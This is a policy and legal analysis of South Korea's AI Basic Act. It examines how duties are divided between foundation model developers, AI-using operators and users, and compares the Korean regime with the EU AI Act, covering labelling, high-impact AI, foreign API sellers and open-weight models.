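# Should Korea's AI law place obligations on foundation model developers or only on deployers?

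## Who the Korean law regulates and what it asks of them

South Korea's AI Basic Act, its framework law on artificial intelligence, took effect on 22 January 2026. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) administers it. Much of the Act concerns government bodies, research support and help for industry, but Articles 31 to 36 put duties on businesses. Companies, lawyers and officials were already arguing about who should bear those duties before the law took effect.

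Korea's AI Act already covers both companies that develop and provide AI and companies that build products or services on someone else's AI. The first group includes developers of foundation models, which are large models, trained on broad data, on which others build many different products. The dispute is over how much the Act should require of each group, though it is often framed as whether to regulate developers at all.

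The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA, 2025), a technology trade group, told the ministry in its comments on the draft rules that whoever controls the final application is best placed to manage its risks. It argued that without a clearer split of responsibility, original developers could face liability for changes they neither intended nor controlled. The Seoul law professor Sangchul Park (2026), in *Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, objects that the ministry has shifted duties onto developers and resellers while letting off the hospitals and employers that apply AI to people. Park has also been involved in the policymaking, having advised the ministry against an EU-style law in 2021 and later chaired a group whose draft contributed to the government's reform plan.

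### Four roles and one supply chain

Article 2 of the Act defines two kinds of "AI business operators", the only parties with duties under the Act. An AI developer is a person or body that develops AI and provides it. An AI-using operator provides AI products or services using AI that a developer has provided. The article also defines a user as someone who receives an AI product or service. An affected person, in the English wording of the Taiwanese university NYCU, is one whose "life, physical safety, and fundamental rights are significantly affected" by it.

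The Korean law firm Shin & Kim classifies Naver and OpenAI as developers, and Wrtn Technologies, which runs a writing service on AI models, as an AI-using operator. It classifies a YouTuber who makes videos with OpenAI's Sora as a user, who has no obligations under the Act. A company can be both a developer and an AI-using operator, for instance if it develops a generative model and uses it to offer loan screening.

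Suppose a model company sells access to a language model, a second company builds a chatbot on it, and a bank buys the chatbot. The first two are easy to classify, but the bank's role depends on how it uses the chatbot. If loan officers use it internally to help judge applications, the bank is only a user, and the applicant is an affected person. If the bank puts the chatbot on its website to answer customers, it is providing an AI service, so it is an AI-using operator and the customer is a user. In *우리 회사 'AI 지도' 그려야*, the lawyer 이 (2026) likewise classes an online shop that connects an outside model to its customer chatbot as an AI-using operator, but says a firm does not become one merely because its staff summarise documents with AI.

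| Party | Role in Korea, as MSIT reads the Act | Role in the EU |
|---|---|---|
| Model company | AI developer | Provider (of the model) |
| Chatbot company | AI-using operator | Provider (of the system) |
| Bank, staff use only | User | Deployer |
| Bank, chatbot offered to customers | AI-using operator | Deployer |
| Loan applicant | Affected person | Affected person |

### Why "deployer" misleads

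The bank's rows show why the word "deployer" is difficult here. In EU law, a deployer is anyone who uses an AI system in their work, such as a hospital that buys a diagnostic tool or an employer that buys hiring software. Both can have legal duties towards patients or applicants. Under Korea's AI law, the same hospital or employer is usually a user with no duties.

English writing on the Act obscures this by using different names for the same role. Shin & Kim calls it an "AI-using business operator" in one client note and an "AI deployer" in another, *AI Basic Act Update* (2026). The law firm Cooley warns that the Korean definitions do not correspond at all to the EU's "provider" and "deployer".

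A proposal to put duties "only on deployers" could mean either of two policies. One would relieve model developers and leave the duties with chatbot companies and other AI-using operators, which would shrink the Act. The other would move the duties to banks, hospitals and employers, most of which have none today, and so extend the law to many organisations outside the AI industry. Someone who favours the first policy could easily oppose the second.

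Park gives a hiring example in which Company A develops a recruitment tool, B resells it, C uses it to hire, and D applies for a job. The EU AI Act requires A and C to protect D, while the Korean Act, as MSIT reads it, requires A and B to protect C. Park thinks this protects the wrong party, since C often has more bargaining power than a start-up reseller and can protect itself by contract.

Hospitals and employers are classed as users in MSIT's guidelines, not in the Act itself, and the guidelines do not bind the courts. Park argues that a company providing services "by use of" a developer's AI more naturally means the organisation that applies that AI, particularly because the drafters modelled the Act on the EU law. If a court agreed, many Korean organisations would acquire duties without any change to the statute. Businesses also seem to consider the question open. In October 2026 a Korean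 business federation asked for 19 changes to the Act. *사내용 AI까지 규제?* (박, 2026) reports the federation's complaint that AI used only inside a company falls under the same rules as AI services for outside customers.

### The duties, article by article

Articles 31 to 35 all place duties on the "AI business operator" without distinguishing developers from AI-using operators. The ministry's decree and guidelines make that distinction, and the last column below follows Park's summary of them.

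| Article | Duty | When it applies under the Act | Who bears it under MSIT's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31(1) | Tell users in advance that a product runs on high-impact or generative AI | When providing a product or service using such AI | AI-using operator |
| 31(2) | Label output as AI-generated | When providing generative AI, or a product or service using it | AI-using operator |
| 31(3) | Give clear notice that realistic sound, images or video are artificial | When providing such output | AI-using operator |
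| 32 | Identify, assess and reduce risks; monitor and respond to accidents; report to MSIT | For systems above a threshold of training compute | Developer |
| 33 | Check beforehand whether the AI is high-impact | When providing AI, or a product or service using it | Developer |
| 34 | Manage risk, explain results, protect users, ensure human oversight, keep records | When providing high-impact AI, or a product or service using it | Both |
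| 35 | Try to assess effects on fundamental rights | When providing a product or service using high-impact AI | AI-using operator |

The statute's wording hints at a division of duties. Articles 31(2), 33 and 34 cover the supply of AI as such, which fits a company that only sells access to a model. Articles 31(1) and 35 mention only products and services, which is closer to the definition of an AI-using operator. But the wording does not always match MSIT's allocation. Article 31(2) could be read to make a pure model supplier responsible for labelling, yet MSIT assigns that duty to the AI-using operator. For Article 33, Andrew Eichen, writing for the privacy association IAPP, advises documenting the check for every system a company develops or deploys.

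The decree sets the Article 32 threshold for training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model) at 10²⁶. Article 36 requires large foreign businesses without a Korean office to appoint a domestic representative.

"High-impact AI" means AI used in a listed area that may seriously affect life, physical safety or fundamental rights. In CSET's translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), the list includes energy, drinking water, health care, medical devices, nuclear facilities, biometric analysis in criminal investigations, hiring and loan assessment, transport, decisions by public bodies and the assessment of school pupils. The guidelines make this broad category much narrower, because in many areas a system generally does not count as high-impact if a person with proper authority actually reviews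 its output and makes the final decision. According to Park, MSIT has said that few current uses qualify beyond self-driving cars at Level 4 or above, which drive themselves without human help in set conditions.

For most companies, the duty that matters day to day is probably notice and labelling under Article 31. MSIT's help desk had received 461 online queries by September 2026, and 조 (2026), in *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*, reports that 212 of them concerned this article. The article exempts some AI, including AI whose use is already obvious and AI that serves only the operator's internal work.

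Most of these duties are owed to users. Article 31(1) requires the chatbot company to tell its user about the AI, and when the bank's own staff use the tool, that user is the bank. The article does not require anyone to tell the loan applicant. The risk measures in Article 34 likewise include a plan for protecting users. MSIT's guidelines recommend considering affected persons as well, though Park finds no basis for that in the statute. Article 35 also covers affected persons because it concerns people's fundamental rights, but it only requires the operator to "endeavor" to make an assessment and carries no penalty for failing to.

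### From nineteen bills to a law in force

Korea's first attempt at an AI law was a combined bill that a parliamentary subcommittee approved in February 2023. Civil society groups and the National Human Rights Commission objected to its principle of allowing AI first and regulating later, and the bill lapsed when that parliament's term ended in 2024. Members of the next parliament introduced nineteen bills, which the science and ICT committee merged on 26 November 2024. When the merged bill reached the legislation and judiciary committee, the committee's chairman proposed passing the bill first and fixing any gaps by amendment.

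The full National Assembly passed the bill on 26 December 2024. The vote was 260 to 1, with three abstentions, according to the reporter 이 (2026) in *AI기본법 연구반, 조문화 착수…제도개선 속도낸다*. The Ministry of Science and ICT (MSIT) released draft rules in September 2025 and took formal comments on the enforcement decree from 12 November to 22 December, ending a month before the Act came into force.

An amended law and decree followed on 21 July 2026. According to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026), the changes included a requirement for public bodies to consider AI products first and support for people who have difficulty using AI. These are promotional measures. KLRI's official English contents list for the amended Act (2026) shows all the inserted articles in the chapter on developing the industry, outside the duties in Articles 31 to 36.

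### What binds, and what happens to those who disobey

The rules have four layers, according to Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations*. The Act is at the top. The enforcement decree comes next, has legal force, and fills in thresholds, exceptions and procedures. Article 27 of the decree lets an AI-using operator rely on some of the developer's compliance work. Below the decree, ministerial notices specify what companies should document and when they should file it. The guidelines at the bottom are not binding and give examples, checklists and forms.

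Some of the minister's notices have more legal force than others. Article 32 directs the minister to set out how companies must carry out the safety duties for high-compute models. For the high-impact duties, Article 34 only allows the minister to "recommend" that operators follow the published details. Much of what companies treat as Korean AI law is therefore advice, including the classification of a bank or hospital as a user.

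The maximum fine is 30 million won, about US$21,000. A company can be fined directly for failing to tell users in advance that a product uses AI, or for failing to appoint a required domestic representative. If a company breaches the labelling rules or the high-impact duties, MSIT first issues a corrective order, and the company is fined only if it disobeys. The fine is trivial for a large model developer, so an order to change or suspend a service is the more serious threat.

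Even these sanctions are mostly on hold. MSIT announced a grace period of at least one year. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the ministry will generally defer investigations and fines during this period, except in cases of serious social harm, such as loss of life or human rights violations. Shin & Kim include corrective orders in the grace period, whereas Eichen points out that the ministry keeps the power to issue them. Both can be right, since the ministry could keep this power without using it during the grace period.

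Neither the fine nor the grace period appears to have changed by early December 2026, but a wider reform is under way. In March, MSIT set up a study group of about 50 people, divided into legal scholars, industry and civil society. In September, a second group began turning the first group's discussions into draft articles. An official involved said the drafters may offer two versions of an article where opinions are sharply split. The ministry planned to pursue the reform in the fourth quarter. It is also rewriting the guidelines on what counts as high-impact AI, with a target of January 2027, according to 서울신문's *“AI 늦출 여유 없다”…정부, 고영향 AI 기준 내년 상반기 구체화* (2026). The grace period could end as early as that month.

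## A Korean service built on another company's model

A Korean lender could build a customer chatbot on a language model bought from another company, fine-tune that model (train it further on the lender's own data) to screen loan applications, or build its own screening model and use it only in-house. The Act assigns roles separately for each service, so a lender that did all three could hold several roles at once.

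### One lender in three versions

For its chatbot, the lender is an AI-using operator, like the bank with a chatbot on its website, so it must give customers advance notice and label the output. The high-impact duties do not apply as long as the chatbot only explains products and plays no part in deciding who gets a loan.

In *우리 회사는 AI를 '쓰는' 쪽 or '제공하는' 쪽*, a column published by 정 (2026), the lawyer Lee Geun-woo writes that whether a company uses AI or provides it depends on whom the AI reaches. In an example from MSIT's guidelines, a film company that makes its computer graphics with AI is only a user, because its audience receives a film. Lee compares the company to a bakery, which uses an oven but does not sell ovens.

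In Lee's reading, a lender that fine-tunes the model to screen loans becomes an AI developer, because the supplier of a general-purpose language model did not plan for the model to assess credit. Loan assessment is a high-impact area, so the lender must then carry out the Article 33 check. It must also take the Article 34 measures unless a loan officer with real authority makes the final decision.

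However, a company counts as a developer only if it provides its AI as well as develops it. A lender that sells its fine-tuned model to smaller lenders clearly does both. If it runs the model only on its own applicants, it provides them with loans, but it is doubtful whether it also provides AI.

This doubt is greatest for a lender that builds its own model for in-house use. Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at the Korean firm Bae, Kim & Lee, warned at a forum in Seoul on 16 November 2026 that such a lender could claim to be neither a developer nor an AI-using operator, and so to have no duty to tell applicants that AI is assessing them. Applicants who do not know about the AI can hardly contest its results. Kang wants the law clarified so that nobody can rely on such a claim.

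If the reading were right, a lender that builds its own screening tool would be better off than one that buys it. The buyer is a user and has no duties, but the seller still has to assess and manage the tool's risks. When a lender builds its own tool, there is no seller, so nobody would have any duties under the Act.

The decree contains some evidence against the reading. Article 23(4) exempts businesses from the transparency duties of notice and labelling for AI that serves only internal work. The drafters would have had less need for this exemption if internal AI were already outside the Act. The exemption also does not cover the high-impact duties. This is an inference from the decree's structure, however, and no court has ruled on it.

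Korea's Personal Information Protection Act gives applicants some protection by letting them ask for an explanation of a fully automated decision that significantly affects them. That right does not help when an employee formally makes the decision but relies heavily on the model's score.

| What the lender does | Role in Korea | Main duties under the Act | Role in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts a customer chatbot on a bought-in model | AI-using operator | Advance notice, labelling | Provider and deployer |
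| Fine-tunes the model to screen loans | AI developer, if it also "provides" the AI | High-impact check and Article 34 measures | Provider and deployer, high-risk system |
| Builds its own model for in-house screening | Disputed | Disputed, possibly none | Provider and deployer, high-risk system |

The EU column has no gap because the EU AI Act counts a company as a provider if it develops a system and puts it into service under its own name, even if it does so for its own use and supplies the system to no one else.

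### When a modification creates a new developer

Under MSIT's guidelines, an operator becomes a developer when it makes a major functional change to an AI system. Incidental work, such as tuning performance while preparing a product for the market, does not count. For anything more, the factors are whether the original developer could have foreseen the change, whether it alters the system's purpose or use, and whether it alters the system's structure or functions.

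Lee thinks a company that adds written instructions and a search of its own documents to a general-purpose model will probably remain an operator under this test. Hiring a contractor does not always keep a company from being the developer. A lender that specifies the functions and effectively controls the design may count as the developer even though another firm wrote the code.

The guidelines do not make clear how much fine-tuning counts as a major change, which would give a company the developer's status. BSA (2025), a software trade group whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Salesforce, complained to the ministry that operators inevitably configure or fine-tune the systems they buy. The draft guidelines it quoted suggested that a system's purpose matters most. Under that draft, a company that built a general-purpose model into its own high-impact system had made a major change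 and took on the developer's status.

Under that approach, how a company uses a model matters more than how much it retrains it. A lender could fine-tune a model heavily to answer mortgage questions and remain an operator. But it could become a developer just by instructing the model to grade applicants, without any retraining.

Article 25 of the EU AI Act leads to a similar result for the loan model. A deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it substantially modifies one, or if it changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. Foreseeability matters here too, since a substantial modification is one that the original provider did not plan for when it assessed the system. Unlike the Korean test, Article 25 also makes a company the provider if it puts its own name on a finished high-risk system. In Korea, a lender that rebranded a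 screening product and offered it to others unchanged would apparently remain an operator.

### What an operator can take over from the developer

Decree Article 27 aims to spare operators from repeating work that the developer has already done on a high-impact system. As Lee describes the final text, it works like this:

1. The developer carries out some or all of three measures: a risk management plan, a way of explaining results, and a plan for protecting users.
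2. An AI-using operator receives the AI from that developer. The measures that the developer has carried out now count as the operator's own.
3. The operator loses this benefit if it makes a major functional change, for instance by markedly altering the original purpose.
4. Human oversight remains the operator's job in any case, and so does keeping the documents that record the measures.
5. The operator must be able to show that the developer really took the measures. It may ask for the necessary material, but the developer need only "endeavour" to cooperate.

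This is much less generous than some early commentary suggested. In *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite*, a commentary for the privacy association IAPP, Min wrote that an operator need do nothing separate if the original developer has complied. Min was describing the September 2025 draft, which came close to that. If a developer had carried out all or even part of the three measures, the draft treated the operator as having met every duty in Article 34(1), including human oversight.

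BSA asked the ministry to delete the clause partly for this reason. It pointed out that a developer cannot oversee a system on the operator's behalf, because only the operator knows the setting in which people use it. The ministry kept the clause but narrowed it, so Min's claim does not hold for the final decree. Even under the draft, an operator had to give notice and label output.

Article 27 does not help the lender in any of the three versions. The chatbot creates no high-impact duties to pass on, the fine-tuned model has undergone a major change, and the in-house model has no outside developer. The article helps a company that supplies a finished high-impact product largely as it received it, such as a reseller of hiring software. It does little for companies that build high-impact services on foundation models, because a foundation model's developer will rarely have prepared a plan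 for managing the risks of a specific use such as Korean loan screening.

Yet these are the companies that most need the developer's documents. A lender cannot easily explain a credit decision if it does not know what data shaped the underlying model or where the model tends to fail. Article 27 gives operators the right to ask for material, so a lender that has become a developer by modifying the model may not have that right. Lee sensibly advises securing the documents by contract, but a small Korean firm will have little leverage over a large model company.

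EU law handles this point better. When a company becomes the new provider under Article 25, the original provider must cooperate closely and supply the necessary information and technical access. The original provider is exempt only if it has clearly stated that its system must not be turned into a high-risk one. That exception is wide, since a model company could put such a statement in its standard terms, but its customers would then at least know that they could not count on its help.

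### Who should mark AI output

Part of the work of labelling AI output is technically easier for the model's developer than for the chatbot company. MSIT's guidelines let the chatbot company choose between a mark that people can perceive and one that only software can read. A company that picks the machine-readable mark must still tell people at least once, in text or speech, that AI made the output, and 조 reports complaints that this requirement makes invisible watermarks hardly worth using. Realistic artificial sound, images or video must carry a notice that people can clearly recognise.

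The EU requires both kinds of mark, and neither replaces the other. According to 김 (2026), in *EU, AI법 투명성 구체화…"한국, 책임 주체·면제 기준 보완 필요*, Article 50 of the EU AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. Providers must build machine-readable marks into generated output. Deployers must put a visible notice on deepfakes, and on AI-written text about public affairs that they publish without substantial human review.

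The case for dividing the work is that developers and deployers have access to different parts of the process. Anyone who publishes an image can add a caption or write a line into the file's metadata. But a company that uses the model through an API usually does not control the generation process, so it cannot embed a watermark at that stage. A legal-sector source quoted by 조 argued for this reason that the marking duty should fall on model developers.

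Ahn Cheol-soo, a People Power Party lawmaker, introduced a bill on 26 July 2026. It would require AI developers to mark output in a machine-readable way and AI-using operators to mark it so that users can recognise it (안, 2026, *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*). The bill was still pending in mid-November.

A single advertisement may pass through a foundation model company, an API business, an app maker, an advertiser and a content platform, and the Act does not clearly define where each one's responsibility ends. In 김's report, Jung Won-jun, a senior researcher at the law firm Lee & Ko, proposes that providers supply machine-readable marks, detection tools and technical documents, that service operators notify people when they first see the content, and that platforms preserve existing marks. He would also apply lighter rules to spelling correction, ordinary editing and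 internal use. He argues that if Korea's rules differ too much from international practice, Korean exporters will have to build separate versions of their products and comply with two sets of rules.

Ahn's bill differs from EU law, however, on who must watermark AI output. The EU requires the provider of an AI system to mark its output in machine-readable form, and a lender that builds its own chatbot on someone else's model counts as a provider. Ahn's bill would place the duty on the company that developed the AI. A Korean chatbot company could therefore be free of the watermarking duty at home but still have it for the same chatbot in Europe.

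CCIA takes the opposite view from Ahn. It asked the ministry to place the transparency duties on the companies that build services, which it calls deployers, and to exempt developers, who often cannot see how customers present their models. That is a good reason to make the service responsible for visible notices. But a developer can embed a machine-readable mark without knowing where the output will appear, so it is a weak reason to exempt developers from that duty.

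### The quarrel over dividing the other duties

At a policy debate on 30 November 2026, Han Seung-hye of the Korea Internet Corporations Association warned that service providers could be held responsible for technical elements they cannot change themselves. The debate concerned a separate AI user-protection law that Korea's media regulator is preparing, but the concern applies equally to the AI Basic Act.

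The complaint is only partly convincing. The company running the service cannot rewrite a bought-in model, but it chooses and tests the model, limits what customers can do with it and decides whether to launch. The complaint is much stronger when the model changes after launch. At the November forum where Kang spoke, Jeong Jun-hwa of the National Assembly Research Service asked who should be responsible when a model that was sound at delivery develops a fault through later training or an update. Article 27 deals with changes that the operator makes, but it does not settle what happens when the developer updates a model used by a lender that has changed nothing.

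The two international trade associations both want separate duties for each role. CCIA would make service builders primarily responsible for risk management and keep the clause that credits them with the developer's work. BSA would remove that clause and apply high-impact duties only to finished systems, not to the underlying models. Both proposals would leave model developers with few duties, as might be expected from associations whose members include companies that sell models.

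Another problem with CCIA's plan is that a service builder could be responsible for risks it has no right to learn about. The plan moves the main responsibility to the service builder, but its proposed wording still only requires the developer to "endeavour" to cooperate.

The Federation of Korean Industries, which made October's 19 proposals, has noticed this. It agrees with CCIA that whoever turns an ordinary AI tool into a high-impact one should manage the resulting risks. But 박 reports that it also wants to require developers to give their plans for risk management, explanation and user protection to the companies that use their AI. In exchange, it would drop the requirement to publish how companies meet their high-impact duties, since much of that material consists of technical secrets. This is probably a good trade for an operator but a worse one for an applicant, because the public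 would see less than it does now.

The federation asks for lighter treatment of internal workplace AI that is not high-impact. It also wants affiliated companies that share a system to count as internal users if they meet security and management requirements. At present, a company that shares a model with an affiliate may be providing it to a separate legal entity. Because the request excludes high-impact AI, lawmakers could grant it in full and still hold a lender responsible for in-house loan screening.

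Park's objection that hospitals and employers escape obligations by counting as "users" concerns the applicant rather than the firms in the supply chain. Lee's bakery comparison is the best defence of the ministry's position. It works well for films but badly for loans, because a screening model can affect who gets credit, whereas an oven has no effect on who may buy bread. The trade associations propose dividing the duties more neatly between developers and AI-using operators, but this would not help the applicant if the bank remained outside both groups.

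The government faces the same problem in its "AI for everyone" project, which supports three consortia, led by SK Telecom, Kakao and KT, in offering AI services to the public. The launch is planned for December 2026. The lawmaker Kim Jang-gyeom asked who would be responsible if such a service gave someone wrong advice about claiming the basic pension, since several companies and models are involved in each answer. The ministry replied that it would discuss using the terms of use to set out each company's role in handling complaints and compensation. It is also considering letting users see the records they need to prove harm. For now, then, the ministry is also relying on contracts to assign responsibilities that the Act leaves open.

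### Where the reform stands

The ministry's 50-member study group began work in March. A ZDNet Korea headline of 27 March, which appears in the site's later coverage, listed deployers among the subjects under review, along with deepfakes and safety. If "deployer" has its EU meaning, the category could bring banks, hospitals and employers under the Act. The drafting group that started in September includes leading members of the study group and is also considering AI agents and the amendments already before the National Assembly.

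As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have followed up with a bill dividing the duties. The Act came up for amendment in October, but Newspim reports that the change was about training data, which projects built with government support must make available through a state data hub.

A decision in November gives a better idea of what the government might accept. 김 (2026) reports in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정* that the National AI Strategy Committee resolved that ministries should generally amend the AI Basic Act and other existing laws before proposing new ones, and should clarify companies' present duties before adding more. Splitting labelling between developers and operators fits that policy fairly well. A deployer category is harder to reconcile with it because it would create new duties for thousands of organisations. The committee did allow for fast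 legislation where AI misuse poses a real danger to life, safety or basic rights and existing law is inadequate, so supporters of the category would probably have to show that in-house screening meets that standard.

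## Foreign models reached by API and openly released models

Korean companies and the ministry both have a harder time getting documents from a model supplier when it is abroad. The Act almost certainly covers a US company that sells Korean firms access to its model through an API, an interface that passes their requests to a model on the seller's own servers. It is uncertain whether the Act covers a foreign lab that publishes a model's weights (its trained parameters) for anyone to download for free and has no Korean customers. Korea would struggle to enforce the Act against either.

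### The American API seller

Article 4 applies the Act to conduct abroad that affects Korea's market or users. The lawyer 이 (2026), in *[AI & LAW] 국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*, takes this to include companies that have no server or office in Korea but offer a service in Korean or earn money from Korean users. A company that sells API access to Korean businesses clearly affects the market, and it is also an AI developer, like OpenAI.

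The Act places few duties on a foreign company that sells only API access to a model below the training-compute threshold, even if the ministry can fully enforce the Act against it. Such a company has no duty to give notice or label output, although it would have both duties for a chatbot of its own. It must check whether its AI is high-impact, but a general-purpose model usually becomes high-impact only when a customer applies it to something like hiring, and the customer then takes on the developer's role. A company whose model is above the threshold also has safety duties.

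### When a foreign company needs a representative

Under Article 29 of the decree, a foreign company with no office in Korea must appoint a domestic representative if it meets any one of these conditions:

- total revenue of at least 1 trillion won (about US$662 million) in the previous year
- AI service revenue of at least 10 billion won (about US$6.6 million) in the previous year
- an average of at least one million Korean users a day over the last three months of the previous year
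- a past fine for disobeying a suspension or corrective order from MSIT

Accounts differ on whether the 10-billion-won condition counts only revenue from Korea. 문영수 (2026) reported in *AI로 만든 게임 스샷도 워터마크 표시하나요?* that 이 described it as revenue from AI services in Korea at an August seminar held by her law firm, Hwawoo. Neither her column a month later nor the International Trade Administration limits it to Korea. A US start-up with API sales of $50 million worldwide, including $1 million in Korea, would need a representative if worldwide revenue counts, but not if only Korean revenue does. In 이's summary of the decree, "domestic" describes the users and not the revenue, which favours counting worldwide revenue.

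The user count is a harder problem for API sellers. If two million Koreans a day talk to a Korean company's chatbot that runs on a US model, it is unclear whether the US company has two million users or none. These people receive their AI service from the chatbot company, which suggests that under the Act they are users of that company alone. CCIA complained that the ministry's explanation of the draft rules could class the chatbot company as a user too, in which case the US company would have one user in this example. But every request reaches the US company's servers, and a rule meant to cover businesses with a large effect on Korea would miss much of that effect if it ignored those requests.

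The revenue conditions will cover most large sellers anyway, which makes the question less important. A company with one million daily users through Korean apps reaches 10 billion won in annual revenue if it earns 10,000 won a year from each, or about 27 won a day. The user count determines coverage mainly for cheap models from companies with modest total revenue.

A foreign company with a Korean subsidiary may still need a domestic representative. An MSIT official said the duty depends on who actually operates the service, so a company whose overseas headquarters operates it still needs a representative. That reading fits the rule's purpose better than its wording, which refers to companies without an address or business office in Korea. Anthropic, for example, opened a Seoul office on 17 June 2026 (Nam, 2026, *Anthropic opens Seoul office to expand ties with Korean AI ecosystem*). A company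 with such an office could plausibly argue that Article 36 no longer applies to it.

### What the representative does, and who has one

A representative's three tasks are to submit the results of the safety measures required for high-compute models, ask the ministry to confirm whether a system is high-impact, and support the company's high-impact measures, including by checking that the documents are current and accurate. The representative can be a person or a firm and need not be Korean, but it must have an address or business office in Korea. The ministry's help desk also expects it to communicate well in Korean. The company must give the ministry the representative's contact details and publish them online. If the representative breaks the law while doing this work, the Act treats the company as having done so.

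None of the representative's three tasks concerns notice, labelling or complaints from the public. The representative connects the ministry with the developer but does not give Korean start-ups any new right to the developer's technical documents. If an API seller's model is below the compute threshold, its representative may have almost nothing to do.

By 7 August 2026, more than six months after the Act took effect, only Anthropic had both appointed a representative and completed its filing. Google was correcting its application and OpenAI had not completed one, according to *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐* (이나연, 2026). The ministry planned to press the main foreign companies in meetings before the end of the year. There appears to be no more recent public count.

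Several of the companies had discussed the Act with the ministry since before it took effect, and people in the industry told 이나연 that this made a formal appointment seem less urgent. Some may also be waiting for the rules to settle. A bill that Cho In-chul of the Democratic Party and others introduced in May would require companies to favor a Korean subsidiary as their representative, name a contact person and report any change. Korea's privacy law already requires foreign companies to appoint their Korean subsidiary if they have one. Before that rule took effect in October 2025, the privacy regulator found 16 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, that had a subsidiary but had appointed a law firm or another company. OpenAI has since completed its appointment under the privacy law, according to the DigitalToday reporter Son, but that does not satisfy the AI Basic Act.

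The penalty gives foreign companies little reason to appoint a representative quickly. The decree sets the fine for not doing so at 20 million won, whether it is a company's first violation or its third. 이 regards this as strict, since there is no lighter fine for a first violation. But a flat fine also means that a company pays no more for refusing than for forgetting. For a company that just meets the 1-trillion-won condition, the fine is 0.002% of annual revenue. The grace period has generally put the fine on hold.

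### Whether Korean firms carry the load

The ministry can inspect a chatbot company in Seoul and order it to change its service more easily than it can make a developer in California hand over test results. If a fault in a foreign model harms someone, the Korean company using the model is therefore likely to be held responsible first. Korean developers such as Naver have a related complaint, since they deal with the ministry directly while a foreign rival can delay its paperwork.

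This argument is strongest for high-impact services, where a Korean company depends on the developer's documents. It is weak for notice and labelling, because MSIT gives those duties to AI-using operators wherever the model comes from. A Korean chatbot company would have the same duties even if every foreign developer had a representative in Seoul.

Suspending a foreign service would be a more serious sanction than a fine, but it would also hurt Korean customers. They learned in June 2026 how much they depend on decisions made abroad, when Anthropic barred foreign nationals from its most advanced models after a US government order. Nam (2026) presented the ban as a reason for Korea to develop its own models in *Ban on foreign access to Anthropic models highlights need for AI sovereignty*. A Korean suspension order could cut off the same businesses, so the ministry would probably use it only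 in an extreme case.

US trade groups oppose applying the law more strongly to foreign developers. CCIA said that developers, particularly those abroad, have a limited view of their customers' products, and it asked Korea to accept compliance with equivalent foreign disclosure rules. It also warned that the compute threshold would mainly affect US companies and could conflict with Korea's commitments at the World Trade Organization and under the Korea–US free trade agreement. BSA wanted companies to keep their safety documents and give them to the ministry only when it was investigating actual harm, which would remove most of the representative's first task.

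The argument that the law discriminates against foreign companies concerns the threshold, not the requirement to appoint a domestic representative, which CCIA's comments on the draft decree did not challenge. That requirement, in Article 36, does treat foreign companies differently, but mainly by giving the ministry the kind of contact it already has at any Korean company. Making the representative more useful by requiring it to pass documents to Korean customers would be a modest change. CCIA's proposal on foreign disclosure rules would save exporters some duplicate work, but it would not help a Korean company that lacks information about the model it uses.

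### Free weights and the meaning of "provide"

Open-weight and open-source models are different, though people often call any downloadable model open source. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model, but its licence may restrict what they do with it. Open-source AI is less restricted, since the definitions that 권영환 compares in *오픈소스AI 개념 및 글로벌 오픈소스 모델 동향* all require the freedom to use, study, modify and share it.

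The Act does not seem to exempt foreign models reached by API or openly released models. No article title in the KLRI contents list mentions open source, and Eichen's and the International Trade Administration's summaries of the decree and guidelines describe no such exemption. This is fairly good evidence against a general exemption, although a notice or guideline could still contain a narrow one.

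The lab's position therefore depends on what it means to "provide" AI, and on the requirement, in CCIA's translation, that an AI business operator be "engaged in a business related to the artificial intelligence industry". On a broad reading, a lab provides its model when it makes the weights available for Koreans to download. Nothing in the definition requires payment, and the test in Article 4 is the effect in Korea, which could come entirely from downloads the lab knows nothing about. On a narrow reading, providing AI means supplying it to someone in the course of business, so a lab that is funded by grants and sells nothing does not provide AI.

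On the narrow reading, a Korean start-up that builds a chatbot on the lab's weights may not be an AI-using operator, because an AI-using operator has to use a developer's AI and the lab would not be a developer. If so, the start-up's customers would lose the notice and labelling they would get from any other chatbot. A court would probably try to avoid that result, for instance by treating the start-up itself as a developer.

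The most sensible test seems to be why someone released the model. A cloud company that gives away weights to attract customers is in the AI business, even if it never charges for the model, while a student who uploads a weekend project probably is not. Universities and individuals have no blanket exemption, since the definition expressly includes organisations, individuals and government agencies, but the word "business" may exclude some of them. A university that publishes a model with a research paper has a good case for being outside the Act, but a weaker one if it also sells support for the model or runs a paid version. Researchers who only try out someone else's model have a stronger case, because the guidelines exclude internal experiments and testing from the AI-using operator's role.

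Even on the broad reading, Korea could do little about the lab in this example. The lab has too little revenue to need a representative, and it cannot know how many Koreans use its model each day because they run it on their own computers. Even if the ministry reached the lab and ordered it to withdraw the model, the copies already in Korea would still work. By contrast, the law can require a large technology company that publishes free weights to appoint a representative if its total revenue is above 1 trillion won, even if it earns nothing in Korea.

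In practice, responsibility for an open model in Korea falls on the company that builds a service with it. It has no supplier to ask for help, but it has more control than an API customer. It can test the model as long as it likes and add a watermark while the model generates output. The model also stays the same after launch until the company installs a new version, whereas an API supplier can change the model itself.

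### What the EU does differently

Article 54 of the EU AI Act requires foreign providers of general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, the EU's term for roughly what others call foundation models, to appoint an authorised representative before offering a model in the EU, regardless of their revenue or number of users. The representative must verify that the provider has prepared its technical documentation, keep a copy for ten years and answer the AI Office, the EU body that supervises these models. If the representative has reason to think the provider is breaking its obligations, it must resign and tell the AI Office why, whereas a Korean representative has no comparable duty.

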